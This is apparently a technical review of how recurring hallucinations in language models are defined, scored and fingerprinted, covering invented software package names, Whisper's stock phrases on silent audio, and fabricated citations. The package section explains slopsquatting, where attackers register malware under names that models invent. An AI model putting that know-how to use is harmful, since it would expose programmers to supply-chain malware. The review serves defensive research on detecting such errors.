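# Detecting and fingerprinting recurring hallucinations in language models

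## What counts as a recurring hallucination, and how detectors are scored

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact but that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source the user supplied. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. The resulting text usually reads smoothly whether or not it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) therefore treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, one kind of model error.

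Many hallucinations recur. A model may give the same wrong answer every time someone asks a certain question, and models from competing companies may invent the same software package. Once someone has caught and recorded a recurring error, they can look for it again. But a popular way to detect hallucinations is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust answers that change, which misses wrong answers that stay the same.

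### Judging an answer against the world or against a source

"Hallucination" entered the field as a machine translation term for a translation unrelated to its source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*). Researchers now apply the word under two standards. Factuality requires a statement to agree with the world. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia fails this standard, since the capital is Riyadh (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*). Faithfulness requires a statement to agree with a supplied source. A summary fails this standard if it claims that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019 (Cossio, 2025, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*).

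An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the source. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, that an answer can also follow its source closely but be false because the source is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify in advance what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by those specifications.

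Researchers disagree about whether to count extra claims that the reference text doesn't support. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. Alansari and Luqman count such an addition as a hallucination if it is not in the reference text, even if it is true. Liu and colleagues label a claim "unknown" if the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it, and an unknown claim alone does not make the output a hallucination.

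Answers that admit doubt are another such case. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because "I don't know" already warns the reader. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The choice of definition affects how detectors are evaluated. On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average score to answers that expressed doubt, though the detectors differed widely. If an evaluator counts those answers as hallucinations, a detector can get a good result by flagging answers that already express doubt.

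Detector experiments often use a cruder definition than any of these, counting a wrong answer to a quiz question with a known solution as a hallucination. Most scores in this field therefore measure how well detectors spot wrong answers.

### Four senses of "recurring"

An error can recur when someone gives the same model the same prompt again. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run may produce different wording or a different answer. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), Darshan and colleagues asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each question three times. In one example, a model was asked what sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball all three times, though he plays football. In another, about who composed *The Mission*, the answers included James Horner and The Doors but never Ennio Morricone, who wrote it. Darshan and colleagues call repeated errors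 like the first "ghost" hallucinations and unstable ones like the second "flickering" hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "self-consistent" and "inconsistent" errors, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the terms "stubborn" and "transient".

The rules behind these names differ in strictness. Darshan and colleagues call an error repeated if more than half of the samples agree, so two out of three is enough. *Too Consistent to Detect* compares 15 random samples with the greedy answer, the one a model gives when it always takes the most probable token, and calls an error consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. Darshan and colleagues also exclude every question that the model got right at least once in three tries, whereas *Too Consistent to Detect* requires only the greedy answer to be wrong. Any figure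 for the share of errors that repeat therefore depends partly on the rule used.

A hallucination can recur across prompts in two ways. The model may repeat a wrong answer when the question is rephrased, which Kim and colleagues tested with 30 paraphrases of each question. Or it may invent the same thing in response to unrelated requests. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put 39,969 programming prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, once each, and counted 1,098 mentions of nonexistent software packages, with only 605 distinct names among them.

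Errors also recur across models. Churilov ran the same prompts on five models from four companies, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 104 invented package names appeared in all five. How much models share depends on the kind of error. In code for the programming language Rust, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55% of invented modules appeared in more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice tests. If two models were both wrong and chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Real models agree substantially when both are wrong, and more accurate models agree more, which makes one strong model less useful for checking another.

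Even so, whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues examined 347 questions that the open models LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B both got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA made a repeated error and Dream an unstable one. The reverse happened on only 17.

The last sense is recurrence over time. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that Ben Williamson, an education researcher, kept finding citations of a "phantom article" under his own name. The article had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay wrote *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. These citations are limited evidence about models, because people can copy a false reference once it is in print, and Tay notes that such references existed before language models did. A cleaner test is to rerun old prompts on new models, as Churilov did with prompts that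 an earlier team had used on models from 2023 and 2024.

### The trouble with "confabulation"

Some researchers call certain hallucinations "confabulations", but they use the word in opposite senses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that no paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

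The wrong Sotorasib answer is a confabulation under the 2024 paper's definition, but a semantic illusion under the 2026 paper's if at least one tested setting produces the right variant. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still uses "confabulation" in the older sense, for answers that contradict each other from run to run.

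"Unstable error" and "repeated error" avoid the clash, though neither exactly matches what Kim and colleagues mean. Their test requires the model to be wrong under every phrasing, but the wrong answers can differ. A model that names a different wrong composer on every run therefore confabulates in both senses.

### Single errors, types of error, and fingerprints

Williamson's phantom article, "Education Governance and Datafication", supposedly written with Nelli Piattoeva, is a single recurring error because the same false item keeps appearing. It also belongs to a recurring type. A paper featured in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* traces such citations to a recombination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) lists real author names on fictitious titles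 among the common ways models fabricate references. Someone who searches for the phantom title will find every later copy of it but will miss the next invented title credited to two other real scholars, which is a new item of the same type.

A fingerprint is a stored description that lets a person or a program recognise a hallucination when it recurs. The simplest form is an entry in a list, such as one of Churilov's 104 package names. Each entry matches only one error.

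A fingerprint can also be a pattern of failed checks. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or other details. In a library catalogue, the first kind has no matching record, while the second matches a record but differs from it in some fields. This kind of fingerprint can catch a hallucination that nobody has seen before, if it fails the checks in a known pattern.

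The remaining form is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the units that produce these numbers, are enough to predict whether the model will hallucinate. "Model fingerprinting" is the separate task of identifying which model wrote a text or runs behind a service, as in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026).

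### What a detector can see

A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an output, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. The model being examined is called the generator. Detectors differ in how much of the generator they can inspect, with levels of access usually called black-box, gray-box and white-box.

Black-box detectors use only the text a model generates. Some of those in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) prompt the generator to rate its confidence, and others sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. Black-box detectors can also check claims against an outside source. Gray-box detectors add token probabilities, which some companies release along with the text. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) points out that they can score a single answer without generating more samples. White-box detectors read activations and other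 internal quantities, which is usually practical only for someone who hosts the model, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026).

Access to the model thus limits the choice of fingerprint. A customer of a closed commercial model can use lists and failed checks but cannot read its activations. Farquhar and colleagues had neither probabilities nor activations for GPT-4, because these were not available at the time, so they used a version of semantic entropy that needs only the text. Semantic entropy measures how widely resampled answers spread over different meanings.

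### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hallucinated. It flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all checked answers that are hallucinated, is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, is 60 / 100, or 60%. The false positive rate, the share of correct answers that it flags, is 90 / 900, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 60 / 150, or 40%. Recall and precision follow the formulas in *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark of detectors. Accuracy would mislead here because the detector classifies 870 of the 1,000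 answers correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it, the detector might catch 90 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flag 270 correct answers. Recall would rise to 90% and the false positive rate to 30%, while precision would drop to 25%. Some papers fix one of these figures so that readers can compare detectors. *D²HScore* (2025), for instance, reports the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

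Most papers also report the AUC, or AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. With 100 hallucinated and 900 correct answers, there are 90,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 means the detector ranks 76,500 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC combines recall with the false positive rate. It does not change with the base rate, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) gives this as a reason to use it when comparing models that err at different rates. Precision depends on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms where hallucinations are rare. Farquhar and colleagues describe the AUC as capturing "both precision and recall", but strictly it does not include precision.

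An overall AUC also may not show which errors a detector catches. A detector might separate unstable hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.9 but do no better than guessing (0.5) on repeated errors. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the overall AUC is the average, 0.7. The same detector would score higher on a test set with a smaller share of repeated errors. Darshan and colleagues therefore compute a separate AUC for each kind of error.

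Scores also depend on the unit being judged, which may be a whole response, a single claim, or the exact stretch of text that is wrong. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00. They conclude that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks define and measure the error in much the same way.

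## Listing invented names that come back: software packages and stock phrases

A program can check outputs against a list of invented names with little compute and without access to the model. This kind of fingerprint suits software packages because a public registry shows which names exist.

A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own. Python programmers get packages from a registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, usually by typing an install command with the package's name. If a model suggests a package that does not exist, the command normally fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can ask models for code, note which package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. The next programmer who trusts the model's suggestion installs the malware. This attack is called slopsquatting,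 a term that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

### From prompts to a list of names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, set the baseline for later work. They took half their prompts from popular Stack Overflow questions and had Llama 2 70B write the other half by turning descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. Sixteen models then wrote Python code for these prompts, and 14 of them also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

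The next step, extracting the package names, is difficult because the import statements usually found in code name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that supplies it. Python programmers write "import cv2", for example, to use a package called opencv-python. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of outputs, and also asked each model which packages the code needed and which the original task would need. They compared every name with copies of the PyPI and npm lists from 10 January 2024, and counted any missing name as a hallucination.

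The models produced 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 19.7% of them were invented. There were 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, 5.2% of the package names from OpenAI's GPT models, the only commercial ones tested, were invented, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov's five newer models gave 199,840 responses to the same prompts in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, so the best of the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, similar to the commercial models. The comparison between the two years is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models the two extra questions. The results also do not extend to small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time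 Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

Checking names against a registry avoids relying on the model's own judgement of whether a package exists, which has had mixed results in tests. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were more than 75% accurate in judging names they had produced, but the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven models on the names of "skills", small files of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a particular task and that users download from registries, as they do packages. The models rejected about nine in ten of the names they had produced, whether real or invented. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy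 on real names and on invented ones, was 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The skill format dates from December 2025, after most of these models' training data ends, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

### How often the same name comes back

A list of invented names is useful only if the names recur. To measure this, Spracklen and colleagues sampled 500 prompts that had led to an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The original name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in some of the runs in the other 18%. A name seen in a single run is nearly as likely to never return as to return every time, so whoever builds the list needs repeat runs to find out which names recur.

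When Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to more probable tokens, the rate of invented packages rose by 1.16% on average. At least some of the invented names must therefore be among the models' most probable continuations, so their recurrence is not an accident of random sampling.

Churilov drew one response per prompt, so there is no data on repetition across runs. The closest newer measurement is for skills. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven setups (a model alone or inside an agent program) and identified the most frequent invented name for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name 7.8 times out of ten on average, and in 53% of cases it gave the same name all ten times. Open models repeated their most common invention only 1.5 to 2.0 times.

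The 53% and the earlier 43% are not directly comparable. Spracklen and colleagues chose each name first and then checked whether it recurred, so a name could score zero. Yuan and colleagues chose the most frequent name after seeing all ten runs, which guarantees at least one appearance and raises the figures. Even with this upward bias, the open models scored low, so the strong repetition found in 2024 does not extend to every model and every kind of name.

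Yuan and colleagues also calculated what share of invented recommendations a short list of names would cover. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 25 most frequent names made up 63% of its invented recommendations in the repetition experiment, and the top 50 made up 96%. Across all seven setups, the top 500 names covered 57%. They present these numbers as a measure of how many names an attacker would need, but a defender could block the same names. However, they scored the names on the same runs they took them from, so coverage on new prompts would probably be lower.

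### Names that several models share

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models were closely related.

Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of names that both models invented by the number that at least one of them invented. The index is 0 if two lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most similar lists, with 344 shared names out of 1,005, an index of 0.342. The average over all ten pairs was 0.219, and the lowest was 0.173.

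The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's data, but they account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). A list of just these 104 names would thus have matched a large part of the errors in this experiment. However, all five models answered the same prompts, and users with other requests might see these names less often.

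Churilov proposes two reasons for the overlap. The first is shared training data. If tutorials and forum posts call a package by its module name or a nickname, every model trained on those pages learns the same wrong name. The second is that models overextend naming conventions. Some npm names begin with the name of the organisation that owns them, and a model trained on many such names can invent another that looks right but was never published. Churilov could not tell which reason explains the high overlap between DeepSeek and GPT.

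Other studies give both ideas some support. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, about 45% of the supposedly invented packages were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, which the models had treated as separate downloads. Different models overlap more on these mix-ups than on other invented names (the average Jaccard index is 0.44 against 0.16), which would be expected if the models had learned the same half-correct facts. Some invented names also come from other programming languages. Among the other invented Rust names that appeared more than ten times, 39% clearly came from another language or platform, and Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models were remembering packages that had since been deleted, but this explained only 0.17% of the names.

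### False entries in the list

If a real name gets onto the list by mistake, the detector raises a false alarm every time that name appears. This can easily happen, as it did in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which compared names with registry lists from 2025 that were out of date by the time the models ran. For the fourth version, in November 2026, Churilov checked each name against the live registries, using two lookup methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. Of 3,445 candidate names, 2,282 met this standard.

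| | PyPI | npm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate names | 2,299 | 1,146 | 3,445 |
| Fragments of code or file paths, not package names | −313 | −383 | −696 |
| Names the registry would not accept | −81 | −150 | −231 |
| Import names of real packages | −54 | 0 | −54 |
| Packages that existed before the model named them | −84 | −77 | −161 |
| Status unclear | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| Confirmed as invented | 1,746 | 536 | 2,282 |

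Most of the discarded entries came from the extraction step, such as file paths and placeholders. Few were import names, but these caused more miscounts because models use them constantly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the revision removed 296 mentions that earlier versions had counted as invented, and 189 of these were import names of real packages, where the lookup had wrongly flagged correct code. Twenty-six names that all five models seemed to have invented were also correct imports. The list of names that every model produces looks the most valuable, but it is also prone to this mistake because all models know the popular modules.

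Someone may register an invented name after the model has produced it, so a lookup today would find a real package. Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the response, and kept 25 names on the list because their packages were created after the response.

Modules that come with the programming language need no download, so they are missing from the registry and can be miscounted as invented packages. None of Churilov's candidates were such modules, but *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* had to correct for them, which lowered its measured rate for Python from 32.3% to 24.7%.

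Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, describe a coding assistant that checks package names and tries again if it finds a suspicious one. Their first version searched the whole response, mistook ordinary words such as "python" and "github" in the English text for package names, and gave up on 79% of prompts. That share fell to 57% after they limited the search to code, and to about 30% after they added a table of 24 import names and fixed a mismatch between software versions. The prompt sets only partly overlapped, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each repair, but much of what the first version flagged was evidently not hallucinated.

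### Who registers the names

Attackers can use a list of invented names as easily as defenders can, so researchers usually keep such lists private. Spracklen and colleagues share theirs only with verified researchers. Churilov meant to do the same, but on 30 April 2026 accidentally published the list of names shared by all models, and it stayed public until 7 November. Churilov then used the mistake to test whether publication attracts attackers, in which case people should have registered the published names more often than the others.

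People registered published names no more often than unpublished ones. They registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which matched published names with similar unpublished ones, they registered 0 of 87 and 2 of 101. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it is stronger evidence against a rush to register published names than against a small increase.

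Only one of the 25 registered packages was known to carry malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to block the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, even though the registries had deleted the malicious packages.

Reports from outside academia show that people and programs act on invented names. According to the security company Aikido, a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its projects. In January 2026 an Aikido researcher registered another invented package name that AI agents were already trying to run. These are single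 cases, picked because they were striking, and Aikido sells protection against attacks that exploit invented names.

Attackers have also begun to imitate the package names that models invent. In August 2026, someone published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours under plausible names of this kind, according to Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, on the French technology site Clubic. The report does not establish that any model suggests those names.

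### Stock phrases in speech recognition

List matching also works outside programming. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, generates its transcript token by token, much as a chatbot generates an answer. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper often produces text anyway. All such text is hallucinated, so researchers can collect examples without judging each one.

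In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35% of these hallucinations, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. Many of the phrases, including subtitle credits, come from online videos, and Barański and colleagues attribute them to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

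Deleting "thank you" wherever it appears would damage many correct transcripts, because people often do say it. Barański and colleagues therefore limited their list, which they call a "bag of hallucinations", to phrases that appeared more than four times in their experiment and to which a simple statistical model of English assigned a low probability. The list includes "thanks for watching" but not "thank you", "so", "okay" or "I'm sorry".

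This caution reduces recall considerably. The common phrases that the filter rejects make up at least 39% of the hallucinations in the experiment, and outputs that appeared only once make up another 33%. The list can therefore match at most 28% of Whisper's hallucinations on these recordings.

The program first removes loops of repeated words from a transcript, then deletes every phrase on the list. Barański and colleagues tested this on 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, after adding new non-speech sounds before or after the speech. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Without any correction, the rate was 104.8%; it can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Removing loops and listed phrases reduced it to 17.1%. Using a separate program to cut out stretches without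 speech before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%. When the added sounds overlapped with the speech, the rates were somewhat higher, but the methods ranked in the same order.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the list, because Barański and colleagues tested it only together with the removal of loops. Before the clean-up, 71% of the hallucinations they detected involved loops and 47% involved phrases on the list (some involved both). They report that no detected hallucinations remained afterwards, which was bound to happen because they counted a hallucination as detected if it was a loop or on the list, and the clean-up deletes exactly those.

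The test also provides little evidence about wrongly deleted speech, because the recordings came from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Few of them are likely to have read out "thanks for watching", but the host of a video channel might say it at the end of every episode. Barański and colleagues suggest adapting the list to its use. For example, someone who transcribes doctors' dictation can safely delete subtitle credits. They also describe a second check, which takes more computing time and compares a suspicious phrase with the audio to see whether its sounds have plausible lengths.

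Later work has tried to reduce hallucinations without a list. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, changed the activations of Whisper large-v3 while it processed the audio. The share of non-speech recordings for which it wrote text fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Because this method acts before Whisper writes anything, it can also suppress phrases that nobody has listed.

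### Errors that are not on the list

A list of known inventions misses errors that appear only once, and there can be many of them. Of the 41,231 different texts that Whisper produced from non-speech audio, only 1,270 appeared more than once. With more recordings, some of the others would have appeared again, but there would also have been new texts that appeared only once.

Package names can be checked against a list of real names instead of a list of invented ones. A registry lookup does this, so it flags a new invention the first time a model produces it. But the lookup no longer flags a name once someone registers it, so Spracklen and colleagues consider it a poor defence against attackers. A curated list of trusted packages would be safer, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

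Raj and Sahu add a classifier that examines packages that do exist, using the name and public details such as the number of maintainers and whether there is a link to the source code. Of the 179 package names their system flagged, 90 existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed them. Some of these flags are doubtful, however. "PIL" accounts for 36 of the 90, and it is the correct import name for Pillow, a popular image-processing package. The table of import names did not help because the system consults it only when a name is missing from PyPI.

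The same project shows how a classifier can end up working as a list of memorised names without anyone noticing. Raj and Sahu trained theirs on names from one model and tested it on names from others. The first results were excellent, but many names occurred in the data of several models, and 73% of the test items for other models had already appeared in training, so the classifier could have memorised them. Scores stayed high after they properly separated the training and test names, but each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names, too few for a firm conclusion about new ones.

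Many hallucinations are even harder to match against a list, because a wrong answer to a factual question often consists of ordinary words. "Baseball" was the wrong sport for Masahito Noto, but it is the right answer for thousands of other athletes. A list would therefore have to store the question with the answer, and it could still miss the same question worded differently.

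## Sorting invented references by the checks they fail

A program can look up a reference's title, authors, venue and identifier separately. The pattern of failed lookups can reveal the type of invention, even when a model has only just invented the reference and no list can contain it yet.

Conferences have begun to need such checks. GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and found invented references in 53 of them. ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed invented references, but reported a significant false positive rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives both cases as reasons for its benchmark, which tests how well programs and models catch such references. Human reviewers often miss them. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 researchers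 and found that 76.7% of the reviewers among them did not check references thoroughly. The same study asked 13 models for citations, and the share each model invented ranged from 14% to 95%.

Audits such as GhostCite and CITADEL, which covered 2.5 million biomedical papers, measure how common invented references are. These rates do not show whether the same invented reference appeared in several papers, as the phantom article credited to Ben Williamson did. HALLMARK instead covers recurring types of invented references.

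### Fourteen types and six checks

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a file format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are real and 1,490 are hallucinated. The hallucinated ones belong to 14 types in three tiers, ranked by the effort a human checker would need:

- Easy types need one lookup or none. Examples are an identifier that does not exist, an invented conference, authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith", and a year in the future.
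- Medium types require a comparison of several fields. Examples are real authors with an invented title, a real paper with another paper's authors, and a real identifier attached to invented details.
- Hard types include a real title with one or two words changed, and a wholly invented paper with realistic details.

Three of the 14 types are hypothetical, because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found no documented case of them.

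Each entry also comes with the results of six yes-or-no checks. Does the DOI (a permanent code for a publication) lead to a record? Does the title exist in a bibliographic database? Do the authors match the paper? Is the conference or journal real and the right one for this paper? Are the required fields complete? Do the databases agree on the details?

A citation of "Attention Is All You Need", presented at NeurIPS in 2017, could have an identifier that leads nowhere, the correct authors but an invented title, or the wrong conference. The table shows the results for these three errors and two similar ones.

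| Type of error | Identifier resolves | Title exists | Authors match | Venue right | Fields complete | Databases agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Real authors, invented title | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Real paper, wrong venue | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Title changed by a word or two | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
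| Preprint cited as a conference paper | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger spell out the row for the changed title. I inferred the other rows from their rules for building each type, assuming that the reference has a working identifier unless the identifier is the error.

The invented identifier has its own row, but the other four errors share two rows. "Attention Is All You Want" gets the same results as a completely invented title with the same authors. To tell them apart, a checker must also measure how close each title is to the nearest real one. A paper listed under the wrong conference also looks the same as a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) that never appeared at any conference, and the checker needs the paper's publication history to distinguish them.

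Kim, Brendel and Reizinger estimate that only about three of the six checks help to tell types of hallucinated entries apart. Every hallucinated entry fails the check for agreement between databases, so this check separates real entries from hallucinated ones but doesn't help identify the type. Entries almost always pass the check for complete fields, so it also does little to distinguish types.

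### How well real cases fit the types

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested whether the types match practice by sorting 72 invented references from three studies of published papers. Of these, 57 (79%) fitted a single type. The other 15 combined several errors, so they assigned each to the hardest type that applied. Wholly invented papers with realistic details were the most common type, with 40 cases, followed by invented identifiers with 10 and real authors with an invented title with 8.

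The 79% is not an independent test, because the types were partly derived from the same studies. Also, no second person sorted the cases to see whether the results agreed.

A case can also fit one type but fail several checks. Leaving aside the agreement between databases, 63 of 80 real cases failed at least two checks, compared with 118 of 892 entries that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger had made by altering real references. Because real inventions tend to fail more than one check, they are easier to catch but harder to assign to a type by a single failure.

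### Building and labelling the entries

The real entries come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and mostly describe papers at five machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2023. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger kept a paper only if its identifier resolved (where it had one), at least two databases listed the title, and the authors and venue were consistent.

Most of the hallucinated entries are real ones altered by a fixed rule for each type, such as replacing one paper's authors with another's. Others are fictional references written by GPT-5.1, entries crafted by hand to evade particular checks, and 108 entries collected from documented incidents.

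Most entries are labelled by how they were made, so a reference that someone altered counts as hallucinated. The label is wrong when a supposedly fictional reference turns out to exist. A filter removed about 12% of the references generated by GPT-5.1 because they resembled real papers too closely, and a later audit found 52 more real papers that had been labelled as hallucinated. Checking the entries with models would have missed most of these, because the majority verdict of three models was right for only 33% of the 52 real papers, compared with 97.5% of 80 documented hallucinations.

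The altered entries may also make the benchmark too easy. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of them but only 66% of the fictional references it wrote itself, and the main test set has 410 altered entries and 90 of these fictional references. GPT-5.1 caught 89% of the 46 documented cases in that set.

### Recall and false alarms

The main test set has 606 hallucinated and 513 real references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger asked twelve models to judge from memory whether each reference was real. They also tested a simple program that looks up the reference's identifier and screens for obvious faults such as future dates and placeholder names. The table shows results for this program and four of the models.

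| Checker | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The identifier lookup misses most hallucinations because a reference can have a valid identifier, or none, and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same recall, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged more than four times as many real papers. Invented references are rare in real submissions, so most flags would be false alarms even with the better models, and someone has to check each one by hand. Four small Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did worse still and flagged more than 95% of all entries.

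Most models caught nearly all the easy types. The median model caught 52% of references with swapped authors and 67% of those with slightly changed titles, compared with at least 81% of every other main type. Catching a swapped author or a changed title from memory requires recall of the paper's exact authors or title.

The exact figures are less stable than the ranking. The numbers for Claude Opus 4.7 are from September 2026. In May, with the same prompt and settings, its recall was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 7.2%, so the service behind the model's name had changed. The figures also depend on the prompt's wording. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%. The order of the models stayed nearly the same across four versions of the prompt.

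False alarms also affect some authors more than others, depending on where they publish. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false positive rate was 44% for papers from the conference ICML but 9% for papers from CVPR. None of the real ICML entries has a DOI, while all the CVPR entries do.

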